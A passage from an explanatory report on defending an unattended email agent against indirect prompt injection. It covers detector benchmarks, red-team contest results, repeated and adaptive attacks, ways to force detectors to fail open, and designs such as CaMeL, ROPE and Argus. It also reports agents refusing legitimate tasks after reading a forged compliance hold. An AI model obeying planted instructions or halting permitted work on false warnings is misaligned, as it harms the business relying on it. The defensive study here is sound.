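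| Framework, strict | 2.06% | 2.33% | 0.732 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 1.47% | 75.16% | 0.630 | 0.919 |

The framework caught either all of Nvidia's attacks or about 30 of them, depending on the threshold. The judge caught three-quarters of them, with fewer false alarms than the framework at either threshold. The judge did worse than the framework on BIPIA but had a higher average F1. The framework's main advantage is that it can run on the owner's computers without a model call for each message, but screening with a judge is cheap enough that few owners would need this.

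For a mailbox that receives mail from strangers, these results favour a model judge over a text classifier used alone, but they don't show what precision either would achieve there. The contest data contain very few harmless emails, and the test built from them had only 203. Hashmi and colleagues tested texts in isolation and leave testing in a live email pipeline to future work.

They found that an attacker who knows the framework's internals can make it miss attacks, but they don't report how many more it misses. The better measures remain the second phase of Microsoft's contest and the tests of AttriGuard and AgentSentry, in which attacks built to evade a defence succeeded in roughly 7 to 11 percent of cases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks easily got past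 defences whose reported attack success rate had been zero.

### Six defences on small open models

*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) reports much worse results for several common defences. The tests covered nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using AgentDojo's multi-step banking tasks. Combining 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four types of attack gave 576 tests per model.

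Without a defence, the attacks took control of the agent in 82 to 100 percent of tests, depending on the model. The study tested six defences: a warning in the prompt, repeating the user's request after the outside text, paraphrasing that text, spotlighting, a keyword filter and a language model judge. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the models.

| Model | No defence | Best defence | Worst defence |
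|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 81.9% | 83.0% | 88.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

Agents using either Qwen model were slightly more vulnerable with every defence than without it. Zhu, Dong and colleagues suggest that the added text distracts the model. Differences of a point or two could also be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the defences didn't help these models.

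The judge's failure here is hard to reconcile with the 99.4 percent recall of the judge in Microsoft's contest. The two judges worked with different prompts, attacks and agents, and any of these could have affected the results. Readers can therefore infer little about the accuracy of a language model that checks each message until someone tests that model in the pipeline where it will be used.

In at least 89 percent of successful attacks, the agent made the malicious call in the step right after it read the injected instruction, so a check that runs every few steps would usually be too late. The agent's written reasoning also gave little warning, with words such as "suspicious" or "unauthorized" appearing in fewer than 9 percent of successful attacks.

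Classifiers trained on the models' activations did far better. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, they detected between 86 and 100 percent of hijacked runs at the point where the outside text arrived. Waiting until the model was about to call a tool reduced detection with Qwen-3-14B from 97 to 53 percent. But these classifiers were trained on 80 percent of the recorded runs and tested on the other 20 percent, which came from the same tasks and attacks. Hashmi and colleagues had found that random splits of this kind can exaggerate accuracy, so the classifiers need to be tested on attacks from a different source.

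### How well frontier models resist

A strong model may ignore a planted instruction that every detector misses. Dziemian and colleagues tested how well models resist such instructions in a public contest with 464 participants and 13 models from leading developers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest with several of those developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 percent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 percent).

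In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. For an unattended agent, only the action matters, because nobody reads the final answer as it arrives. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1 to 3 percent of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 16 percent.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so no model became harder to break as the contest went on. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. They had an advantage over a stranger who emails a company, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks, and warn against using them to measure the security of a deployed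 product.

Later figures come mostly from the developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a new benchmark that Gray Swan built with Anthropic and others. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. The first four rows below come from this card. The last two come from earlier tests with different attacks, reported by VentureBeat and in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

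| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, new benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, new benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, new benchmark | not given | 43.9% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |

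A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, calculating from the one-attempt figure gives a 38 percent attack success rate within 15 attempts, about twice the measured 20 percent. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard, so further attempts often fail on the same scenarios. An owner therefore can't reliably use the one-attempt figure to estimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

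Attack success depends as much on the task as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface the attack success rate was 78.6 percent, and additional safeguards lowered it only to 57.1 percent. Results were much better by July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 browser agents in 129 test scenarios.

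In OpenAI's own tests, Luna was slightly more resistant than Sol, though it was far less resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August figures in which attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts against Sol and 2.94 percent against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user gives the malicious order, succeeded against Sol only 0.05 percent of the time. An automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote these direct attacks, and OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so this result measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against.

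Both companies see limits in the standard tests. OpenAI considers the commonly used ones saturated because its latest models score too well for the tests to show further progress. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist those attacks and still fail against new ones. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark, which uses such a fixed set.

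In the public test most like an unattended mailbox, people emailed a test agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and tried to make it reveal a secret (Willison, 2026). None of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded. The emails cost $500 in model use, and Google suspended the agent's account because so many arrived.

None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, so the success rate for similar emails is probably below about 0.05 percent. But the agent had an easier job than most business agents. Its instructions prohibited it from revealing credentials, running commands or sending data out because of anything in an email. The wholesaler can't give its accounts-payable agent the same rule, because that agent has to forward invoices that arrive by email.

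## What should happen to a flagged message when nobody is there to look?

An unattended pipeline needs an automatic response to every flag. When attacks are rare, most flagged messages will be harmless, even with a good detector, so the owner has to choose a response that the business can tolerate when the flag is wrong.

### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate is the share of messages that are attacks. Call it *b*, and let *r* be the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Of all messages, the detector correctly flags a share *rb* and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *b*), so its precision is

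P = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

In an example with invented numbers, a mailbox receives 10,000 messages a day, one of them an attack, and the detector has 90 percent recall.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 47% |

Better recall barely improves precision. A detector that caught every attack would raise the precision in the top row to only 1.0 percent, because nearly all the flags come from the 9,999 harmless messages.

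Owners rarely know their base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. The false positive rate can be uncertain too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that reached an F1 above 0.98 on data like its training data but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts they took from public sources. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the result doesn't predict the rate for ordinary mail.

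A detector that screens every tool result has several chances to be wrong in one run. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, one published classifier flagged 30 percent of harmless tool results, which was enough to interrupt 69 percent of the tasks.

### Twenty attempts

An attacker can also send more than one message. If a detector misses 10 percent of attacks and 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past it is

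1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88,

or 88 percent. The agent might still ignore the message that gets through, so this is not the chance of a theft.

Real attempts are often not independent. A text classifier gives identical messages identical scores, so 20 copies of one email either all pass or all fail, and the chance of getting through stays at 10 percent. When a model's output varies from run to run, resending can help an attacker, but less than independent attempts would. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested attacks on a very small open model that obeyed the most effective kind about half the time. Sending one such prompt ten times gave a 93.6 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 99.9 percent for ten independent attempts.

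Targets also differ in difficulty, as the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggested. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot. It lets the success probability vary between requests according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For a large number *N* of attempts on one request, the chance of at least one success is then about

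1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N<sup>−α</sup>,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks as a power of *N*, much more slowly than with independent attempts.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independent attempts would. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) allowed up to 64 adaptive attempts on each of 1,024 web tasks. Success against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49 percent with the original attacks to 65 percent, compared with about 27 percent if attempts were independent. But success against Sonnet 5 rose from 2.05 to only 31 percent, compared with about 73 percent under independence. These figures measure how often agents obeyed the attacks, but detectors face the same attackers, so the 88 percent could also be too high or too low for detectors.

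Repeated attempts also leave evidence, since the detector in the example would flag about 18 of the 20 messages. If the pipeline held everything from a sender after the first flag, the attacker would get past the detector only if the first message did, and the chance would fall back to 10 percent. An attacker with many addresses can avoid this hold. The hold also lets an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox cut off that supplier by deliberately sending a message that gets flagged.

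### Six automatic responses

A missed attack triggers no response, so the third column of this table describes the harm that the response would have prevented.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Time spent reading the log later | Same as for a flagged attack, since logging prevents nothing | Fill the log with alarms to bury a real one |
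| Remove the suspect text | The agent acts on an incomplete message | The planted instruction reaches the agent | Place suspicious wording around text the agent needs |
| Quarantine the message | A genuine request goes unanswered | The whole message reaches the agent | Get suspicious text quoted in other people's replies |
| Continue with fewer tools | Part of the task remains undone | The agent can use every tool for the attacker | Make unfinished work pile up |
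| Delay the action | A late payment or answer | The action takes effect before anyone can cancel it | Hold up urgent work just before a deadline |
| Stop the agent | Everything after the flag remains undone | Further calls add to the harm | Halt a run with a single message |

Logging flagged messages without blocking them makes sense as a trial, because the owner can count false alarms before letting the detector block anything. But the owner can easily leave the detector in this mode by accident. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a screening service whose project-wide setting starts in a mode that inspects but doesn't block. An attack can then succeed despite being flagged, as in ShareLeak, where Microsoft's safety mechanisms reportedly flagged a theft without preventing it.

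Removing the flagged text lets work continue but can change what a message means. If software deletes "please ignore our previous invoice" from a supplier's email, the agent may pay an invoice that the supplier has withdrawn. Google's workplace assistant discards the entire document if it violates the screening policy, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. The agent then needs a rule for handling an email whose invoice has been discarded.

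Quarantine works only if someone eventually checks the quarantined messages. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing, whereas a block applied before the message reaches the model is final. An automatic reply could ask a genuine supplier to use another channel, but an attacker would also learn from it that the detector had caught the message. Participants in Microsoft's email contest had this kind of feedback.

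The pipeline could let the agent continue with fewer tools, so that it can draft an email but not send it. Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, recommends drafts because a person can delete one with a click but can't recall a sent message. Ordinary software must remove the sending tool, since a misled model might ignore an instruction not to use it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a narrower response in a coding agent. A classifier checks proposed actions, and when it blocks one, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, end the run if no person is available. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. At that rate, a run of 100 checked calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, so ending the run at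 every block would waste a lot of work. In AgentSentry's tests, agents also completed far more tasks when they continued from cleaned text than when each alarm ended the run.

A delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a slower check, a call to the supplier or staff returning on Monday. *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code by ao92265, describes a "defer" response that pauses an unattended run at a tool call until someone or something resumes it.

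Copilot Studio can send each proposed tool call to an outside detector. Microsoft tells administrators that a block stops the agent immediately and that the user receives a notice, though an automatically triggered run may have no user to read it. But Microsoft tells detector developers that the agent skips the blocked tool. An owner should test whether the agent stops or only skips the tool, because this determines whether a supplier's invoice still gets a payment task after the detector blocks an email.

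In any product, a flag should stop only the run handling the flagged message and leave the agent available for other messages. Otherwise, anyone who can trigger the detector can shut down an accounts-payable agent with one email.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of all six responses in a working mailbox. AgentSentry's results come from simulated office tasks, and Anthropic's come from programming, where a retry usually does less harm than a late payment would in a mailbox.

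### Provoking caution on purpose

Some attackers want to disrupt work rather than steal something. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) presented attacks that block legitimate requests by triggering false positives in a safety filter. An attacker can also persuade the agent itself to stop working.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) added a false "URGENT COMPLIANCE HOLD" to material that agents read during 51 tasks. The official records showed no such hold, so the agents should have continued. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed without the false warning but failed with it.

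| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

A pipeline that responds to a flag by telling the agent to be careful could therefore help someone who wants to disrupt the business. Gemini completed 96 percent of the tasks without a false warning under both prompts, so a test on harmless messages would not have revealed the problem.

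Xiao then labelled each source by how much the agent should trust it, and told the agent to check any claimed risk against official records or the underlying content before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13 percent with the cautious prompt to 100 percent, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33 to 73 percent. Forged labels made little difference on these tasks because the agents could still check the records.

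The experiment supplied correct labels, but a real pipeline would have to produce its own. In a set of publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31 to 38 percent. The wholesaler can still use the principle. If an email announces a freeze on payments to a supplier, the agent should look for the freeze in the supplier's record and otherwise carry on.

### Setting thresholds by possible harm

Let *q* be the probability that a flagged item is an attack, *H* the loss if the attack goes ahead, and *C* the cost of holding up a harmless item. If the response would prevent the loss, it pays on average when qH > (1 − q)C, which means

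q > C / (C + H).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that calling a supplier about a genuine message costs $50 in staff time and delay, while paying a false bank account loses $20,000. The call is worth making if the chance of an attack is above 0.25 percent, so even a flag with 0.9 percent precision is enough. If the possible loss were only $100, the chance would need to exceed 33 percent. Of the three false positive rates in the earlier table, only 0.01 percent gives flags that reliable.

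*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also uses the example of a call before a large transfer, and notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate. Suppose a company receives 300,000 messages, including one attack that asks for a change of bank details and 300 harmless messages that ask for the same thing. A detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms if it checked every message, with a precision of 0.03 percent. If it checked only the requests to change bank details, it would produce about three false alarms, with a precision of 23 percent.

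A detector's score is usually not a probability, so the owner can't use this cut-off directly as a threshold. A strict threshold isn't always safer. Hashmi and colleagues' threshold for blocking actions missed nearly all of Nvidia's attacks. An owner who used it for bank transfers because blocking is drastic would give the most harmful action the least protection. A lenient threshold suits transfers if the response causes little disruption, such as a short hold.

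A second check can make a lenient threshold more practical. Claude Code's fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of real calls. A slower check of only the blocked calls cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent, but the share of simulated data thefts that got through rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent. The extra seconds would matter in few unattended pipelines.

A threshold alone is too weak for actions that nobody can undo. Even after some 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret in the public test, Willison advised against any production system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. A more skilled attacker might succeed.

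### When the detector gives no answer

Detectors time out, crash and return unreadable results. Engineers say that a system fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if it doesn't.

Microsoft Copilot Studio's connection to outside detectors, still a preview feature, fails open by default. If no verdict arrives within one second, the agent runs the tool, though administrators can set it to block when the detector is late or returns an error. The language model judges described earlier took between 1.5 and 6 seconds per prompt, so with the default setting, an owner who connected one could pay for checks that all finish too late to stop the agent.

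If Google's screening service is unreachable or has an internal error, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform lets requests through unscreened. Gemini Enterprise, by contrast, blocks every request when screening fails if the owner configured the service through the API without choosing a failure mode. The Agent Platform connection also doesn't screen PDFs, so the owner of an invoice agent would have to send attachments to the service separately.

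Claude Code fails closed, meaning that it denies an action when its server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, some of these denials don't appear in the list of recent denials, so an owner who reads only that list could miss a failing detector. Nylas likewise advises developers of email agents to fail closed when a check returns an error.

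An attacker can deliberately make the detector fail. *From Shield to Target* (2026) planted text that made model-based detectors reason at great length, using 13 to 63 times as many tokens and slowing some systems by a factor of up to 148. If the pipeline fails open, the attacker gets past the detector, but if it fails closed, the work stops, and a detector shared by several agents can hold up all of them.

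The pipeline should therefore limit the time and tokens that any one message can use. If a single message times out while others pass normally, the pipeline can reasonably treat it as flagged. If every message times out, the cause is probably an outage, and the pipeline can hold risky actions and retry. Checks that need no model, such as comparing a recipient with the company directory, will usually still work. Vendors document these defaults but don't report how often their detectors fail to return a result in customers' pipelines, so an owner has to measure this.

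### The choice for the accounts-payable agent

The wholesaler can set its responses by action, because one message can lead to both a useful payment task and a harmful forward.

| Proposed action | No flag | Flag or no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Create a payment task using bank details already on record | Create it | Create it, but hold the payment |
| Forward the invoice to the manager listed in the directory | Forward it | Delay until a second check clears it |
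| Change a supplier's bank details | Hold until someone calls the number on record | Same |
| Look up another supplier's price agreement | Refuse | Refuse |
| Email an address outside the company | Save a draft | Refuse |

If the detector flagged the pallet invoice, the payment task and the forward would both stay on hold. If it missed the white text, the agent would process the invoice as usual, but the software would still block the search for the price agreement.

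At a 1 percent false positive rate, the wholesaler would have roughly five false alarms each working day. Invoices due in thirty days can usually wait until a clerk clears the holds in a daily batch. The pipeline should alert the clerk before a held payment falls due and when holds on one supplier suddenly increase, since someone may be deliberately triggering them to delay payments to that supplier.

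## How can the damage from a missed instruction be limited?

A misled agent can do only what its tools and accounts allow. Without access to supplier files or a way to email outsiders, for example, it can't leak a price agreement, even if every detector misses the planted instruction. These limits don't prevent harm the agent can do with the tools it still has.

### Fewer tools, fixed recipients and caps

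Considus, a small developer, makes software that connects AI assistants to a mailbox. Its *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes the software's three settings. The first gives the assistant no tool that can change mail or files. The second lets it file, tag and draft messages but leaves out the five tools that send them, and the third includes every tool. An attacker's email can't get the assistant to use a tool it never received. If the software offered the tool and refused each use, the attacker could try to argue with the refusal.

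The software also lets the assistant write only to addresses from the From, To, Cc or Reply-To line of a message, not to one that appeared only in the body or an attachment. The owner can add exceptions in a configuration file that the assistant can't reach. This rule would stop the white text in the pallet invoice if its outside address appeared only in the body. It wouldn't have stopped Zenity's attack, because the agent sent the data to the person who had written to it. The accounts-payable agent writes only to managers, so a fixed list of their addresses from the company directory is simpler and safer.

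Considus describes its own confirmation step as weak. The assistant is supposed to show the user a message before sending it, but it also sets the flag indicating that the user agreed.

Caps limit the size of a loss. If the payment system lets the agent pay at most *D* dollars a day, and *t* days pass before someone notices a fraud, the loss is at most

D × t.

With a hypothetical cap of $30,000 a day, an attack that starts on Friday and goes unnoticed until Monday could cost $90,000. A daily cap on emails would protect the wholesaler much less, because it would have to allow the several hundred invoices the agent forwards each working day, and one email is enough to leak a price agreement. The fixed rule of one payment task and one forward per invoice is much stricter.

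A separate, restricted account limits what the agent can reach. Copilot Studio triggers use the builder's credentials, so if the finance director builds the agent, a misled agent could use the director's access. The wholesaler could instead build it under an account that can read purchase orders but not supplier contracts.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which ability to remove. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three "should not be permitted to operate autonomously" and requires human approval or another reliable check. These abilities resemble the three conditions for data theft, but the third also covers actions such as altering a record.

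In Meta's example, an assistant called Email-Bot receives a spam message that contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. The last option suits the messages that the wholesaler's agent forwards. But the agent also creates payment tasks, which need their own reliable check, such as a comparison with the purchase order.

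Meta concedes that the rule doesn't fit some sought-after uses well, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. That describes most unattended agents. The rule helps owners who can give up one of the three properties, but others need a different design.

### Separating reading from acting

Willison's Dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, limits the damage by splitting the work between two models, as the strictest form of field parsing does. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't send an email even if the text misleads it. A privileged model chooses the actions without seeing that text.

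The quarantined model's answers still end up in the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that when an agent chooses its tool calls before reading anything, an attacker can't add a call but can still manipulate what goes into the planned ones. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a planted instruction makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the agent then sends. Checking the sequence of actions would not reveal the attack, because the plan always included a reply.

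### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, adds a check on the data to this separation. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out the tool calls and the conditions for making them.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. It stores the results as variables, whose contents the privileged model doesn't see.
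3. When the program needs a fact from free text, it asks the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies it.

This is a form of information flow control, which decides where data may go according to its labels. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example in which a program reads the messages in a channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. Their extension of CaMeL uses four levels, from most to least trusted: fixed text in the program, the user's request, outside data, and output from the quarantined model. If a higher number means less trust, a value *y* computed from *x*<sub>1</sub> to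 *x*<sub>n</sub> has the level

ℓ(y) = max(ℓ(x<sub>1</sub>), …, ℓ(x<sub>n</sub>)).

Bob's address comes from the quarantined model, so it is labeled with the lowest trust level. If a policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, the software rejects the program before calling any tool. It does this even if the address is correct, because the label records only where a value came from.

The label for permitted readers protects data from being sent to the wrong people. If only purchasing staff may read the price agreement, a policy can block any email that would send text derived from it to anyone else.

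Labels can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a variable to "approved" when an email contains a certain word. "Approved" is fixed text in the program, but the email determines whether the program uses it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's interpreter can leave such a variable labelled as trusted.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on ordinary AgentDojo with 15 open models, most of them small. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack.

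| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Average of 15 open models | 59.4% | 24.9% |

The two strongest models lost much less than the others, although each figure in the first four rows has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's security policies, so these losses come only from the separation and the fixed plan. Strict policies would probably increase the losses.

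Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. With the small models, the program often didn't run. For one of them, this happened in 68 percent of runs, and CaMeL averaged about 94,000 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent.

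In the tests by Xu and colleagues, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 2,322 against the undefended agents. In the tests with several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent copied outside text into its instructions for another, whose privileged model then treated that text as a trusted request.

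The same mistake is easy to make in an unattended pipeline. If the trigger puts a supplier's email into the message that starts the agent, as in Microsoft's help-desk exercise, the privileged model reads the email as part of the request. To prevent this, the owner has to store the email as an untrusted variable before starting the agent.

### A fixed plan for the pallet invoice

The wholesaler wants the same thing done with every invoice, so a developer can write the program once and reuse it. This avoids the errors that models make when they write a new program for each run. The program could work as follows:

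1. Store the email as an untrusted value.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number, amount and due date.
3. Use the order number to find the supplier, bank details and manager in the wholesaler's own records.
4. Stop if the amount is higher than the order allows.
5. Create the payment task and forward the invoice to the manager.

Neither the white text nor the auditor's request can add a search for the price agreement, because the program has no such step. The attacker can still influence the extracted values. A false order number could send the invoice to the wrong manager or create a payment task for a real supplier who isn't owed anything, but it couldn't send money to a new account.

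One of the sample policies in *CaMeLoT* blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. An invoice agent always takes the amount from the invoice, so this policy would stop every payment. The wholesaler's policy therefore has to allow an amount from the invoice once the program has compared it with the order.

If the owner tells the agent to deal with whatever suppliers ask, no such program is possible, because the steps depend on the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the separation can't work for such tasks, because the privileged model would have to read the untrusted text to know what to do. The only trusted plan is then whatever the owner's standing rules contain.

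The owner can extend those rules with a list of permitted requests, like the one for help-desk tickets, and write a program for each. The quarantined model then only chooses from this list. An attacker can trigger any item on the list but can't add one, so every item has to be safe for a stranger to request.

### ROPE: checking values instead of plans

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent free to choose its steps, but it checks the sensitive values in the agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the task starts, a model reads only the user's request and sets a rule for each of these values. The rule specifies which origins are acceptable: the request itself, a source that the request names and the platform has authenticated, or the user's own protected records.

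Software records the origin of everything the agent reads. Before a tool call that changes something, ordinary code checks whether each guarded value appears in a text from an accepted origin. The value must appear on its own, not as part of a longer one, so "notevil.com" in an accepted text doesn't permit "evil.com". The check ignores the wording of instructions, so an attacker can't change the result for a given value by rephrasing.

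On AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks often require a change of plan, ROPE reduced attack success to 0.2–0.3 percent on four models. Agents using ROPE completed 22 to 45 percent of clean tasks, compared with 37 to 65 percent without a defence, while agents using CaMeL completed none. The CaMeL failures included tasks in which the user had specified every detail, so they can't all be explained by tasks that leave the action to outside text.

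ROPE's rules depend on the model that sets them. When Gemini 3 Flash set them, attack success rose to 5.8 percent because it loosened many of the rules. An unattended agent has the same standing instructions in every run, so its owner can set the rules once and have a person check them. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, fixed default rules stopped every attack, but the agent completed 25 percent of clean tasks, compared with 37 percent when a strong model adapted the rules to each task.

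One failed task closely resembles the wholesaler's work. A user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because anyone could have written that text. For the same reason, it would block payment of a new supplier's first invoice until someone added the supplier's bank details to the records.

ROPE also assumes that an attacker can't send mail from someone else's authenticated identity. This assumption fails if the attacker has taken over a supplier's mailbox. If the rules accept new bank details from the supplier's verified address, the attacker can redirect payments meant for the supplier.

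### Enforcement by the operating system

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* presents Argus, which runs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Whatever tool an agent uses, its programs must send a request to the kernel to open a file or connect to a server. Argus intercepts these requests without any change to the agent.

Argus takes the user's task from the agent's input and derives a list of permitted files and servers. It holds risky operations, such as sending data over the network or deleting an existing file, until it has checked them. If the list doesn't determine whether an operation is allowed, a language model judges whether it fits the task. Argus also tracks sensitive data as it moves between programs, so one program can't read a password and pass it to another for upload. When Argus rejects an operation, it stops only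 the program responsible, and the agent can try another way.

The tests used 126 attacks on an agent that works by running commands. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of five runs.

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3 → 38.9% | 98.4 → 98.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9 → 27.9% | 100 → 98.4% | 4.7% |
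| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1 → 0% | 96.8 → 96.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8 → 36.9% | 98.4 → 97.6% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1 percent of attacks failed with Argus, but 45.5 percent failed without it because the models didn't carry them out. Argus was weakest against instructions in files, search results and web pages. These instructions lead to operations that also occur in normal work.

CaMeL prevented 54.8 percent of the same attacks on GPT-5.1, and the agent completed 77.0 percent of its tasks. This is far below CaMeL's results elsewhere. CaMeL trusts the user's own task by design, and 15 of the 126 attacks put the malicious instruction there, but this can explain only part of the gap.

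Argus suits a coding agent better than the accounts-payable agent. An agent that uses a hosted mail service makes the same permitted connection whoever the recipient is, and Argus doesn't check the recipient. The owner would also have to keep incoming mail out of the input Argus takes the task from, or an attacker's email could help define what is permitted.

### Harm within permitted actions

Such designs still let some attacks through. Across all their tests with standard attacks, Ma and colleagues counted 51 that succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and required no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. For example, one user asked the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article.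 In the last seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even in an isolated environment, an injected prompt can put sensitive data in a plausible message if the agent is allowed to send email. Labels on the data can catch this, but only if someone has labelled the data correctly and written a policy for it. Before the agent reads any outside data, CapLite, a design proposed by Xu and colleagues, fixes every call that changes something. It also requires the request to state each recipient and amount. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, but it does not restrict the text of a message.

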